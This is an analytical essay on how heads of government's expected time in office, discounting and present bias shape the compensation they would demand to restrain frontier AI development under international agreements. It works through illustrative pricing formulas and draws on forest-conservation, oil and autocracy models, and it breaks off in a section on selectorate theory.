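# How leaders' expected time in office affects the price of AI restraint

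## Why a leader's time in office matters to an AI agreement

Researchers have drafted several international agreements under which states would limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable AI that anyone can build at a given time. A state that joins gives something up, and other states may have to compensate it. Suppose that this year they offer a head of government investment, access to chips, lower tariffs and a defence guarantee if her country stays away from frontier AI. The largest gains from the technology might have come in three, ten or twenty-five years, and she expects to leave office in about four years. Whether the offer is big enough depends on how much she values those later gains today, which may differ from how much her country values them.

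### What the state gives up, and for how long

AI restraint is a state's commitment to forgo or delay developing frontier AI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) treats a ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI system as the main restriction. The signatories would raise this ceiling in steps as conditions allow. Some progress would continue under the ceiling, since better data and algorithms get more out of the same computing power. But the signatories would forgo much of the AGI payoff, which is the economic, military and political gains that a state expects from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Finke assumes that the signatories would expect unrestricted development to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth, and that they would take the risks as seriously as governments took nuclear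 war in the 1960s.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a country that holds back alone exposes itself to progress abroad, while restraint by both rivals benefits both. A leader who wins a rival's restraint in the same bargain therefore already receives part of the compensation for their own. The reservation price is the smallest additional compensation for which the leader would accept restraint, and it could be zero for a leader sufficiently frightened of the technology.

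It is rarely clear at signing how long the commitment will last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft that would stay in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, with no fixed end date. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with a criterion that would end the whole treaty once the parties had met it. When proposals do include dates, they tend to extend past a leader's time in office. *Agreements Have a Clock* discusses a plan in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. An American president who first took office in January 2029 and won a second term would leave in January 2037, about two years into the pause, and a successor would decide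 whether to keep it.

Compensation for restraint can also come early or late. Upfront compensation arrives at or soon after signature, rather than over the years of restraint. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, discusses sharing AI resources and technology to attract states that are not at the frontier, and much of that sharing would presumably take years. Late benefits carry payer risk, the chance that the state promising them stops delivering, for instance after its own change of leader. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), a study of bargaining before elections, mentions a well-known case, the American withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran.

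### Present value, and whose discount rate

Discounting a future benefit means giving it less weight than an equal benefit today, and its present value is its value after discounting. At 5 per cent a year, a gain of 100 in ten years has a present value of 100/1.05¹⁰, or about 61. The same gain is worth about 86 today if it comes in three years and about 30 if it comes in twenty-five. A decision-maker who used that rate and felt certain of the gain would want at least about 61 now to give up the 100 in year ten.

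Exponential discounting gives a payoff *k* years away the weight δᵏ, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ) and ρ is the yearly discount rate. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this form in 1937. According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), he thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people actually behave that way, but economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple. *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice* (Streich and Levy, 2007) observes that political scientists then borrowed it and gave little further thought to how their subjects trade the present against the future.

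The formula does not specify whose discount rate to use. Some theories of cooperation use the state's, because a state can expect to exist in twenty-five years and the children of its present citizens will live with whatever it has signed. *Time horizons and multilateral enforcement in international cooperation* (2004) assigns a discount rate to each negotiating state and argues that states with higher rates have the stronger bargaining position over goods that one party can use only at another's expense. In *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, Conconi and Sahuguet distinguish the state from its policy-makers. Countries in their model face a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating although both would gain from cooperating. The countries last forever, but policy-makers with much shorter tenures decide whether to cooperate.

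The AI bargain looks more like the second set-up. A treaty binds the state, but a particular person decides whether to sign it, and whoever holds office when the money or chips arrive takes the credit. *In the Shadow of Elections* argues that the deals leaders will accept before a vote depend on how voters judge them and on how much they care about staying in office. If that carries over to AI, the states making the offer have to match what the AGI payoff is worth to the leader. They might secure restraint for less than the country would lose by it over twenty-five years, but even a generous package might fail if its benefits come too late to interest the leader.

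How far the leader's own rate governs the price depends partly on institutions. Many treaties need a legislature's consent, and ministries and armed forces outlast the people who run them. Leaders also answer to a winning coalition, the group whose support they need to stay in power, and some of its members may expect to be around much longer than the leader. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, examines how leaders reward such coalitions with public goods that everyone enjoys and private goods for supporters. It finds that, for a coalition of given size, leaders who have been in power longer spend less on loyalty and devote a larger share of that spending to private goods. That finding concerns years already served, whereas the price of restraint depends on the survival horizon, which is how long a leader expects to stay in office. Time served doesn't necessarily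 predict that horizon, since a leader who has ruled for thirty years may be secure for another ten or may be gravely ill.

### Four meanings of short-termism

Suppose the head of government takes the package and forgoes a much larger gain in year ten. At least four different things could explain her choice, which critics will call short-sighted, and which offers would sway her depends on the explanation.

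A leader may simply be impatient. Frederick and colleagues use "time preference" only for this desire to have a benefit sooner for its own sake, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about the future, including uncertainty. The two are hard to separate in practice. Estimates of people's discount rates show what the researchers call "spectacular variation" across and even within studies, partly because a single number combined several motives.

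A leader may be as patient as anyone but doubt that she will still be in office when the benefits of an agreement arrive. The hazard of losing office, *h*, is the yearly chance that a leader still in power loses it. If *h* is constant, her chance of still governing after *k* years is (1 − *h*)ᵏ. Her effective discount rate is the rate at which she marks down future payoffs because of both impatience and the risk of losing office. For a leader who cares only about her time in office, it is roughly ρ + *h* when both are small, where ρ is the discount rate from impatience alone. The idea that people value the future less when they may not be there to enjoy it goes back, according to Frederick and colleagues, to the Scottish economist John Rae. He wrote in 1834 that people in dangerous occupations and unhealthy climates save little, and gave sailors and soldiers as examples.

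An agreement may itself change how long a leader can expect to stay in office. Voters or generals could punish her for giving up the technology, or reward her for what she got in exchange. *In the Shadow of Elections* treats the election result as dependent on the terms of the agreement, so a foreign government can influence domestic competition through what it offers. A calculation that holds the leader's tenure fixed would miss this effect.

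Present bias, by contrast, is extra weight on the present over every later date, and it makes a decision-maker's plans change as the date arrives. Someone might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later take $100 that day over $110 the next. The usual two-parameter form gives a payoff today the weight 1 and a payoff *k* periods away the weight βδᵏ, with β below 1. A leader with present bias could sincerely favour an AI pause that starts in three years and then refuse it when the three years are up.

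Politics can produce such reversals even when each person is consistent. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, derive β from the rotation of parties in a model of environmental policy: β = 1 − (1 − *p*)Δ/*b*. Here *p* is the chance that the governing party will hold power in a future period, Δ is the extra value of a dollar of public money to the party that spends it, and *b* measures how much the country gains from polluting near its preferred level. There is no bias if the party is sure of keeping power (*p* = 1) or does not care who spends the money (Δ = 0). The bias grows with turnover and polarisation. Each government then hopes that later governments will behave sustainably but puts off the expense itself.

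Furusawa and Lai (2013), in *A Theory of Government Procrastination*, show why it matters to distinguish present bias from a merely high discount rate. They consider a project, such as a dike or a bridge, that costs money immediately and provides benefits for years. A government with a high but constant discount rate either builds the whole project now or never builds it. A present-biased government may want the project built but prefer to leave it to the next government, which leads to delay or construction in stages. Their results do not transfer directly to restraint in exchange for upfront compensation, where the benefits come first and the losses later. There, a present-biased government would likely be tempted to accept the compensation, promise restraint, and reconsider once it has to give something up.

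Finally, the leader may not have looked as far as year ten. She can discount a later gain only if she has considered it, and a planning process that stops at the next election or budget leaves it out. The nineteenth-century economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, whom Frederick and colleagues quote, wrote of future wants "that never come to mind at all". *Shifting Horizons* (Dvir, 2021) investigates how leaders' time horizons in international conflict rule out some policies before anyone compares them. A leader who has overlooked the AGI payoff might accept a low price for giving it up, then ask for more when an adviser shows her a forecast, whereas an impatient leader would keep to her price after reading the same forecast.

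### What a leader still values after leaving

The sum of impatience and hazard holds only for a leader who stops caring on the last day in office, and few people are like that. The legacy weight is the share of a payoff's value that a leader still counts if it arrives after he or she has left office. Furusawa and Lai have such a parameter in their model, which they call α. A governing party gives a benefit *k* periods away the weight

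δᵏ [*p*ₖ + (1 − *p*ₖ)α],

where *p*ₖ is the chance that it will be in office then. If α is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the chance of survival, and tenure has no effect on the price at all. If α is 0, only benefits that arrive during the party's time in power count. Much of the disagreement over whether tenure matters could be restated as a disagreement about this one number.

A leader who faces a constant risk of losing office, and never returns once out, shows a form of present bias if her legacy weight α is between 0 and 1. Her discount rate falls as the date recedes. Over the next few years she discounts mainly because she might lose office, but she expects to be out by year twenty in any case, so only ordinary impatience separates year twenty from year twenty-one. If α is 0, her discounting is steep but still exponential, so her plans are consistent over time. Furusawa and Lai reach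 a similar result for two parties that alternate in power, where the prospect of winning office back also contributes. Their actors are parties, though, so reading α as one person's attitude goes beyond their model.

A leader may give some weight to an AGI payoff that arrives after she leaves office, partly because her allies may be governing by then. She may also care about her family's future. Rae listed the wish to provide for heirs as a motive for saving, and the uncertainty of life as a reason against it. Reputation may matter too. *Political Legacies* (Fong, Malhotra and Margalit, 2019) treats the public's memories of a politician's time in office as part of his or her legacy. It notes that journalists often cite legacy as a motive, but that there has been little empirical work on what the public makes of it. Concern for reputation could make a leader either more or less willing to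 restrain AI, since she might hope to be remembered for preventing a catastrophe or fear being blamed for signing away the century's most valuable technology.

Leaders' personal safety after leaving office may also affect how they value an agreement. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) contrasts the Clintons, who earned $140 million from speeches between 2007 and 2015, with rulers for whom leaving power is dangerous. Of the African rulers who had lost power since the end of the Cold War, 23 per cent went into exile, about 8 per cent went to jail and 5 per cent were killed. Goemans (2008) adds in *Which Way Out?* that a leader's later fate depends heavily on whether they leave through illness, by the regular rules or in a coup. For a leader facing those odds, the AGI payoff in year ten may matter mainly as a means of staying in power until then. An offer of safe retirement, which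 benefits the leader from the day they leave, could be worth more to them than anything paid to the treasury. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* similarly argues that leaders in armed conflicts concede more readily when the outcome has less effect on their tenure and when losing office would harm them less. Whether this also holds for concessions over AI is untested.

### What the evidence has to answer

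No published study appears to have measured how a serving leader discounts the AGI payoff. This section's sources on discounting and tenure come from economics, environmental policy and the study of war, and the AI proposals contain little about leaders' careers. Any estimate for AI therefore has to rely on research from neighbouring fields, and how useful that research is depends on three questions.

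Secure leaders usually differ from insecure ones in many ways besides how long they expect to stay in office. An informative test of whether expected tenure changes what leaders do therefore compares leaders who differ in expected tenure and little else.

Regime type may affect the price of AI restraint even when leaders have the same tenure. Democracies and autocracies differ in how long leaders last, but also in who makes up the winning coalition and what happens to leaders after they leave office, and each of these could affect the price by itself.

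Does either of them change which packages leaders accept? A leader who discounts the future heavily in every other respect could still turn down an AI bargain because she distrusts the payer or expects the AGI payoff before her term ends. The relevant evidence would show leaders choosing between money now and money later when they must give up something valuable in return.

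## What a leader would charge: the arithmetic of tenure and payment dates

A short formula shows how much a leader's tenure could affect the price of AI restraint. All the prices calculated with it below are illustrative. The published models that help interpret the results concern forests and oil.

### What a later payoff is worth to the leader

Suppose a payoff V arrives in year T, and a leader with impatience *r* and legacy weight *w* faces a constant hazard *h* of losing office and never returns once out. Her chance of still governing in year T is exp(−*h*T). In continuous time, Furusawa and Lai's weighting then makes the payoff worth

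V · exp(−*r*T) · [exp(−*h*T) + *w*(1 − exp(−*h*T))]

to her today. Van der Ploeg (2017), in *Rapacious Oil Exploration in face of Regime Switches*, uses the same survival probability for an oil owner who fears that a new government will tax away the revenue. The expected wait until the change is 1/*h*. A leader with a hazard of 20 per cent can therefore expect five more years in office, and one with a hazard of 5 per cent can expect twenty. Call them the insecure leader and the secure leader, and let both have an impatience of 3 per cent.

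| Payoff of 100 | Insecure leader (*h* = 20%) | Secure leader (*h* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| In year 3, *w* = 0 | 50.2 | 78.7 |
| In year 10, *w* = 0 | 10.0 | 44.9 |
| In year 25, *w* = 0 | 0.3 | 13.5 |
| In year 10, *w* = 0.5 | 42.1 | 59.5 |

If the legacy weight *w* is 0, the formula becomes V · exp(−(*r* + *h*)T), and the effective discount rate is 23 per cent for the insecure leader and 8 per cent for the secure one. The secure leader then values a payoff in year 10 about four and a half times as highly as the insecure leader does, but a payoff in year 3 only about one and a half times as highly. Tenure therefore matters less the sooner a leader expects AGI. With a legacy weight of one half, the ratio at year 10 falls to about 1.4 to 1. With a legacy weight of 1, both leaders would value the year-10 payoff at 74.1, the same as a country that discounted at 3 per cent and expected to last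 for ever.

### When a short horizon lowers the price, and when it raises it

On these figures, the insecure leader would give up an AGI payoff of 100 in year 10 for 10.0 today, while the secure leader would want 44.9. But the insecure leader's short horizon also shrinks the value of things other than the AGI payoff.

Compensation is also worth less to a leader if it comes late. If 100 in year 10 replaces a lost 100 in year 10, the risk of losing office reduces the value of both equally, so the secure and insecure leaders are equally satisfied. If the AGI payoff of 100 would have come in year 3 and the compensation comes in year 10, the secure leader needs about 175 and the insecure leader about 500.

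The same goes for the disaster that restraint might avert. Write G for the AGI payoff, D for the expected loss that restraint prevents, and C for any cost that restraint imposes immediately, such as cancelled investment. If φ(T) is the weight that the leader gives to year T, her reservation price in money today is

C + G · φ(T of the payoff) − D · φ(T of the disaster),

or zero if that sum is negative. Suppose that C is zero, the payoff is 100 in year 3 and the expected loss is 150 in year 10. The secure leader asks for 11.3 and the insecure leader for 35.1. Here the short horizon has tripled the price, because it removes most of the reason to be afraid while leaving half of the gain. The effect does not go on for ever. In this example the price peaks at a hazard of almost exactly 20 per cent, and a leader with a hazard of 50 per cent asks for only 19.6, since she has largely stopped caring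 about year 3 as well.

Immediate costs can produce a similar reversal even when the gain and the disaster come in the same year. Suppose restraint costs 10 now, and AGI would bring a payoff of 100 and an expected loss of 120, both in year 10. The secure leader would accept 1.0, because the benefit of averting the disaster, net of the forgone payoff, nearly offsets the immediate cost. The insecure leader wants 8.0, and the price approaches 10 as the risk of losing office rises further.

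Signing can also put a leader's position at immediate risk, and secure leaders have more to lose. Suppose that signing angers generals or voters enough to add five percentage points to the yearly hazard of losing office. With *w* = 0, a leader who values each year in office equally values her remaining time there at 1/(*r* + *h*) years. The added hazard lowers that value from 12.5 to 7.7 for the secure leader, a loss of 4.8, while the insecure leader loses only 0.8. An autocrat or a popular prime minister with decades ahead might therefore refuse a package that a leader on her way out would accept, even if both expected the same from AI.

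A state that holds back also saves the immediate cost of development. If building frontier AI required 20 today for a payoff of 100 in year 10, the secure leader would still want 24.9 to abstain, while the insecure leader would not have built it anyway. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon 1997) found a parallel among investors. It treats the yearly probability of expropriation, π, as an addition to the discount rate, so the weight on next year's income falls from 1/(1 + *r*) to (1 − π)/(1 + *r*). Across countries, a higher estimated risk went with shrinking forests but with slower oil exploration and extraction. Anyone with labour can clear a forest and take the proceeds, whereas an oil field needs a lot of capital before it yields anything. AI built in expensive data centres looks more like the oil field, at least while its main rewards are years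 away.

### Early payment and the successor's choice

If the compensation is instead spread over ten years as a continuous stream of 1 a year, it is worth 3.91 to the insecure leader and 6.88 to the secure one, assuming neither has any legacy weight. Its cost to a payer who discounts at 3 per cent is 8.64.

To offset the AGI payoff in year 10 with a ten-year stream of payments, the payer has to give the insecure leader 2.56 a year, at a present cost of 22.1. Paying upfront would cost 10.0. For the secure leader, the stream costs 56.4 and the upfront payment 44.9. Paying early therefore saves more than half with the insecure leader and about a fifth with the secure one, because the payer is more patient than the recipient. The saving disappears if the head of the paying government is as insecure as the recipient and as indifferent to what happens after she leaves office. To her, a ten-year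 stream of 1 a year costs only 3.91, because her successors will pay most of it.

When a leader who was paid upfront leaves office, her successor inherits the restraint, but the money has already been paid, so the successor forfeits nothing by breaking the agreement. Suppose that a country can resume development at any time and collect the 100 ten years later. Every new insecure leader then values resuming at 10.0, as the first one did, and the payer has to satisfy each of them in turn. An endless stream of 2.3 a year would do this at a cost of 76.9. Paying every leader 10.0 on taking office would have the same expected cost. With secure leaders, both schemes would cost 119.8. Much of the apparent waste in the yearly stream was therefore payment for successors' compliance. The single upfront payment was cheaper because it secured so little of that compliance.

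In *Improving Tropical Forest Financing*, Harstad (2025) proposes contingent loans, in which donors pay forest countries early and demand the money back, with high interest, only if deforestation passes a threshold. He estimates that conservation through such loans would cost 20 to 32 per cent as much as through grants, though the discussion paper had not gone through formal review. The same logic works in the AI example. The payer could give the first insecure leader 10.0 on condition that whoever abandons restraint repays it with interest. An insecure successor would have to hand over more than 10.0 immediately for a prospect worth 10.0 to her, so she would keep the agreement, and the payer would spend 10.0 instead of 76.9.

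Harstad and Storesletten (2023) show in *Conservation by Lending* that the faster policy-makers turn over, the more the payer gains from lending instead of making yearly payments. In their benchmark case, with a permanent, equally patient government and no uncertainty, the loan and the yearly payments cost the same. Turnover makes the loan cheaper than yearly payments because a party that expects its rivals to overexploit the forest wants to constrain them. It will accept a smaller loan to do so, but it needs larger yearly payments.

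The loan is a fragile restraint on AI, however. A secure successor values resumption at 44.9 and would willingly repay 10 to get it. So would an insecure successor if progress elsewhere had brought the payoff within three years, because she would then value resumption at 50.2. A successor might also default. The EfD Initiative's account of Harstad and Storesletten's work notes that the temptation to default limits how much anyone can lend, and a government that expects AGI to make it rich and powerful may not much fear its creditors. Treaties can add other penalties for breaking a promise, but for the repayment clause to work by itself, the repayment has to be large compared with the value of resuming.

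### A known last day, and a leader who changes her mind

A constant hazard of losing office poorly describes a leader who knows when she must go, such as a president barred from another term. If her last day is exactly five years away, her expected tenure equals the insecure leader's, but they value payments differently. With no legacy weight, she values 100 in year 3 at 91.4 (the insecure leader values it at 50.2) and 100 in year 10 at nothing (the insecure leader values it at 10.0).

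The term-limited leader's price can therefore jump when forecasts change. If advisers bring the expected AGI payoff forward from year 6 to year 4, her reservation price rises from 0 to 88.7, while the insecure leader's rises from 25.2 to 39.9. The two also want different payment schedules. A stream of payments that ends on the term-limited leader's last day is worth exactly as much to her as it costs a payer with the same impatience, so she has no reason to insist on money at signature, as long as it arrives before she leaves. Van der Ploeg blames overhasty oil extraction on the threat of removal and not on its certainty, but in a bargain over AI a certain departure date matters a great deal, because the leader values only the instalments paid before it.

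Present bias can lead a leader to break an agreement even if she stays in office throughout. Suppose a leader is sure of her position, discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, and also multiplies the value of everything beyond the present by 0.7. She receives money today and promises restraint from year 3. At that point she could break out for an immediate gain of 100, perhaps from a rush of investment, but would suffer a penalty of 120 a year later. At signing she values the gain at 64.0 and the penalty at 74.5, so she intends to comply. In year 3 the gain is worth 100 to her and the penalty 81.5, so she breaks the agreement. Being paid now and restraining later is the schedule she likes best at signing, but it is also the one she is least likely to honour. A payer who suspects present bias should hold some money back until restraint begins and release it at the times when the leader is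 tempted to break out.

### When the leader doubts the payer

A demand for early payment does not prove that a leader expects to leave soon. Suppose the secure leader thinks there is a yearly hazard of 15 per cent that the payer will stop paying for good. She then discounts promised instalments at 3 + 5 + 15 = 23 per cent a year, and the ten-year stream is worth 3.91 to her, the same as to the insecure leader who trusts the payer completely. A leader certain of keeping office but with a present-bias weight of 0.45 would value it at about 3.9 too, so all three would ask for the money upfront.

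Harstad lists payer risk and political turnover as separate weaknesses of the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, a Brazilian proposal to pay countries each year for standing forest. Investors may withdraw from the fund, which makes future payments uncertain no matter who governs the recipient country. Turnover makes those payments worth less to the incumbent even if the fund is reliable. Either problem weakens the incentive to conserve today.

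The risk that the payer won't pay may also be higher than a forecast of the payer's next election would suggest. Harstad (2016), in *The market for conservation and other hostages*, describes a buyer who wants a seller to preserve something, such as a tropical forest. The seller prefers to conserve if she expects the buyer to pay, but the buyer sees no reason to pay while she is conserving anyway. A state would be in a similarly weak position once it had dismantled its frontier AI programme, so its leader has good reason to want the money first.

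Two tests would help distinguish a secure leader who doubts the payer from an insecure leader. One is to compare their upfront prices. Doubt about the payer lowers the value of the compensation but not of the AGI payoff, so the doubtful secure leader still wants 44.9 upfront, while the insecure leader accepts 10.0. This comparison requires some idea of what each leader expects from AGI, which outsiders rarely have. A cleaner test is to remove the payer's discretion, for example by placing the whole sum with a trusted third party that releases it year by year. The guarantee raises the stream's value to the doubtful leader from 3.91 to 6.88, but the insecure leader gains nothing from it and still asks for cash upfront.

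The third party has to be trustworthy. Kuusela (2013), in *Three Essays in Natural Resource and Environmental Economics*, studied deposits that logging companies forfeit if they damage a forest, and found that the risk that a government won't return the deposits can prevent such schemes from working. The same risk would arise if a state had to deposit its own money as a pledge of AI restraint.

### Whom to pay: Harstad's model

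*The Conservation Multiplier* (Harstad, 2022) examines whether the payer should deal only with the leader, as we have assumed so far. In the model, the party in power decides each period what fraction of a forest to clear and leaves the rest to the next government. The party will hold power in any later period with probability *p*. It gets an extra benefit, Δ, when it clears the land itself rather than another party doing so, because it can spend some of the revenue on its own supporters.

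A party that expects its successors to clear too much has less reason to conserve, since others will take what it saves. Its successors reason likewise. If future governments raise the fraction they clear by one unit, today's government raises its own by

(δ/*c*) · (1 − *p*)Δ / [1 − δ(1 − *x*)],

where δ is the discount factor per period, *c* the scale of clearing costs and *x* the fraction that governments normally clear. The feedback vanishes if the party is sure of keeping power or if Δ is zero. In a rough calibration to Brazil, with four-year periods and *p* of about one in seven, the expression equals 0.69. Any change in incentives then works through repeated rounds of anticipation and ends up about 3.2 times as large as its direct effect. This multiplier helps a donor who can credibly promise future payments. It helps a lobby that pays for clearing too.

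The lobby has an advantage over the donor because it pays once for each hectare and the land stays cleared, while the donor must pay again every period. A governing party that may soon lose power undervalues those later payments. At *p* = 1/7, the lobby's stake in the forest has 3.7 times as much influence on clearing as an equal stake of the donor's. The ratio falls to 1.7 at *p* = 1/2 and to 1 if the party is certain to stay in power.

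Harstad's advice on whom to pay depends on who will still be there to benefit:

- The party in power is the best recipient when it is likely to remain in power, since it can spend the money as it likes and expects to receive the later instalments.
- Public goods are better when turnover is high and the party values them enough even in opposition. If a dollar spent on them is worth γ to every party, and governments clear very little, the condition is *p* < 1 − (1 − γ)/δ. With δ at 0.85, γ must exceed 0.27 when *p* is 1/7 and 0.58 when *p* is 1/2.
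- The lobby is a better recipient than the party if it is more likely to be around later. To beat public goods as well, it must pass a threshold that rises with γ. At γ = 0.5 its chance of remaining the relevant lobby must be at least about 41 per cent.

The pricing formula gives a similar result for public goods. A ten-year stream of payments that benefits the insecure leader only while she is in office is worth 3.91 to her. If the stream instead funded something she valued at half its cost, in or out of office, it would be worth 4.32. The secure leader values the direct payment at 6.88 and would prefer it. But the advice on public goods and the lobby assumes that the donor can commit to future payments. Harstad finds that, at any given moment, the donor is tempted to pay the ruling party directly instead of funding public goods, and gains nothing by switching from the party to the lobby.

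### Is frontier AI like a forest?

The multiplier depends on exploitation being irreversible, as Harstad states. If half of the cleared forest grew back between periods, the lobby's advantage at *p* = 1/7 would fall from 3.7 to 2.7, and with full recovery it would disappear. Building AGI is probably irreversible too. A government could shut down a system, but it could hardly erase the knowledge of how to make it, and copies might survive. A payer needs every successive government to hold back, because supporters of development have to win only once.

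The comparison with forests fits AI restraint imperfectly. A forest that one government spares is still there for the next, at roughly the same value, but a country that stops developing AI while its rivals continue may lose a lead that no later government can recover. If only the lead mattered and it disappeared within a few years, successors would have nothing to gain by resuming, and the payer would need to satisfy only the leader in office at the start. The insecure leader would accept 10.0 to give up something that her country, discounting at 3 per cent, values at 74.1, and no successor could reverse the deal. If the rivals held back too, the lead would survive the pause and each new leader would again be tempted to resume development, much as in Harstad's forest. Building AGI could also get cheaper over time even as the lead shrinks, in which case successors would gain less from resuming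 but find it easier to do.

The models also differ on the direction of tenure's effect. In Harstad's, a party that is less likely to stay in power clears more because the gains from clearing are immediate, whereas in the pricing formula, a leader who is less likely to stay cares less about AGI because its rewards come late. Which model fits AI depends on how quickly a leader can turn development into rewards. Harstad cites the economist Paul Collier on ministers in the Democratic Republic of Congo's transitional government, who knew they had about three years in office. They gave resource companies very generous terms in return for signature bonuses, which let them collect the value of slow-yielding assets at once. A leader who could sell data-centre licences in the same way, or who relied on an investment boom to win the next election, would have a short horizon and a high reservation price.

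The model's account of who should be compensated applies more easily to AI, with frontier AI companies and their investors in place of the farm lobby. If they are likely to outlast the government, Harstad's reasoning implies that they should be compensated for lost business, perhaps through guaranteed purchases of permitted AI services. They might be expensive to satisfy, since they expect a share of the AGI payoff themselves. A defence guarantee or lower tariffs are closer to the public goods in his model, because they remain valuable to a leader's party and country after she leaves office. Cash or chips that she can hand to supporters suit a leader who expects to stay.

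Harstad extends the model to parties that disagree about the forest itself. Each party extracts more than it would if it governed alone, because it expects the other to mismanage what it leaves behind. Paying the conservation-minded party to conserve even more can widen the disagreement and lead the other party to clear faster while in power. If AI policy works the same way in countries where one party wants to race and another wants to pause, rewarding only governments already inclined towards restraint could speed up development under their opponents.

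## Theories of whether democrats or autocrats discount the future more

Democratic leaders stay in office about half as long as autocrats on average, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2008). If only tenure mattered, an autocrat would usually demand more than a democrat to give up an AGI payoff ten years away. Political economists have proposed several reasons why how much a leader demands might depend less on tenure. Their theories concern taxation, foreign aid and economic growth, so every application to AI below is an inference.

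### Olson's bandits

Chinese warlords of the 1920s inspired the theory of government in Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). The warlords taxed heavily and pocketed much of the money, yet most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. A bandit who is about to move on has no reason to leave anything behind. A "stationary bandit", who settles down and keeps other thieves out, can collect more over time by taking only part of each harvest, because his subjects then have a reason to plant the next one.

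A stationary bandit also has an "encompassing interest" in the country, since he gets a share of any growth. If he collects a third of every increase in national income in taxes, he gains by spending on roads or public order until an extra dollar of spending raises national income by only three dollars.

But an autocrat gains more from taxing assets than from seizing them only if he expects to be in office when the taxes come in. One who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than that year's tax on it, and by repudiating his debts. Suppose an estate is worth 100 if the ruler seizes it and otherwise yields 10 a year in tax for ever. With an impatience of 3 per cent and no legacy weight, the secure leader from the earlier examples (a 5 per cent hazard) values the tax at 10/0.08 = 125 and leaves the estate alone. The insecure leader (a 20 per cent hazard) values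 it at 10/0.23, or about 43, and seizes the estate.

A ruler who sells AI restraint for upfront compensation collects the money now, and the country bears the loss later. By Olson's reasoning, an autocrat who expected a coup would accept a low price for giving up a distant AGI payoff, while a secure one would want closer to its full value.

Even a secure autocrat has trouble making credible promises, because no court can hold him to them. Nobody can be sure who will succeed him, and the successor may be short-sighted. Any body strong enough to install the next ruler could also remove the present one, so a dictator cannot tolerate one. Olson therefore sees some sense in hereditary succession. It makes the next ruler easier to predict, and a king who cares about his heirs has a higher legacy weight, so he plans further ahead.

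### What democracies protect, and what elections do to leaders

Olson concedes that elected leaders' horizons are "perhaps even shorter" than the typical autocrat's and that democracies lose a good deal of efficiency as a result. He bases his case for democracy on the courts. The rule of law that makes a president leave after losing an election also protects property and contracts, whoever governs. Olson points to people in secure democracies who set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, and to capital that moves from dictatorships to stable democracies even when returns there are modest.

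He also argues that a democratic majority has a larger stake in national income than an autocrat does. In his example, taxes bring either ruler a third of national income, but the majority earns another third in the market. If AGI raised national income by 300, the autocrat would gain 100 and the majority 200. A government that faithfully represented the majority would ask twice as much for restraint as an equally patient autocrat. AGI might remove this difference, because it could replace much of the work from which the majority earns its income.

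Olson's legal argument applies less well to AI because nobody owns the AGI payoff yet, so courts cannot protect it as they would a factory or a bond. Workers in 2040 cannot sue over growth that a government gave up in 2027. AI companies might sue over lost licences or data centres, but those claims would cover only a small part of the loss. The elected leader's own horizon therefore matters more here than it does for property. Incumbents like to campaign on prosperity that voters can already see. Compensation that arrives before the election adds to that prosperity, but an AGI payoff in year ten does not. Harstad and Kessler's result that party turnover produces present bias is another reason to expect elected leaders to undervalue that payoff.

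A democracy's respect for contracts at home only partly removes payer risk. Its citizens can enforce a long contract with the government in court, but a foreign government that accepts a promise of yearly payments usually can't sue if the payer's next president stops them.

### Fixed terms and open-ended rule

Whether a leader's time in power has a known end may matter more than how long it is likely to last. *Property Rights Under Administrator-Dictators* (Goldberg and Milchtaich 2013) compares two men whom the English crown appointed to rule New England in the 1680s with nearly absolute power. Joseph Dudley was president for only a few months, but he came from a leading Massachusetts family and could expect to remain influential there all his life. He became a director of a private bank that was to lend its own notes against land, and his council made the notes legal tender. His successor,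 Sir Edmund Andros, was an English soldier who could expect to stay a few years at most. Andros declared all land titles invalid, and the partners abandoned the bank.

In Goldberg and Milchtaich's model, a ruler who will almost certainly be gone by a particular date immediately confiscates all he can, even if that date is several years away. A ruler whose expected remaining time stays the same from year to year can refrain from confiscation indefinitely, even if that time is short. As in other repeated games, a ruler near a known end has nothing to gain from a good reputation, and because everyone can foresee this, the reputation loses its value earlier too. The New England episode illustrates the model but doesn't really test it, because Andros was also an outsider and a lifelong servant of the Stuart kings, which gave him a separate reason to treat Massachusetts as hostile territory.

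If this holds for AI restraint, payments conditional on compliance can work with a prime minister who could lose office in any month, but they would have to be large because she discounts future payments heavily. They become less effective with a president as her last day in office approaches, unless she cares what her party receives afterwards.

### Why a small coalition can make a concession cheap

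Selectorate theory starts from the number of people a leader has to satisfy. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) call these people the winning coalition, of size W. They are drawn from the selectorate, of size S, which is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The selectorate is the electorate in a mass democracy, but in a one-party state it may be the party's members, with a small group of powerful members as the winning coalition.

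Suppose a leader has $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would give everyone in the country a benefit worth $20. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, she can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. Leaders with large coalitions therefore rely more on public goods.

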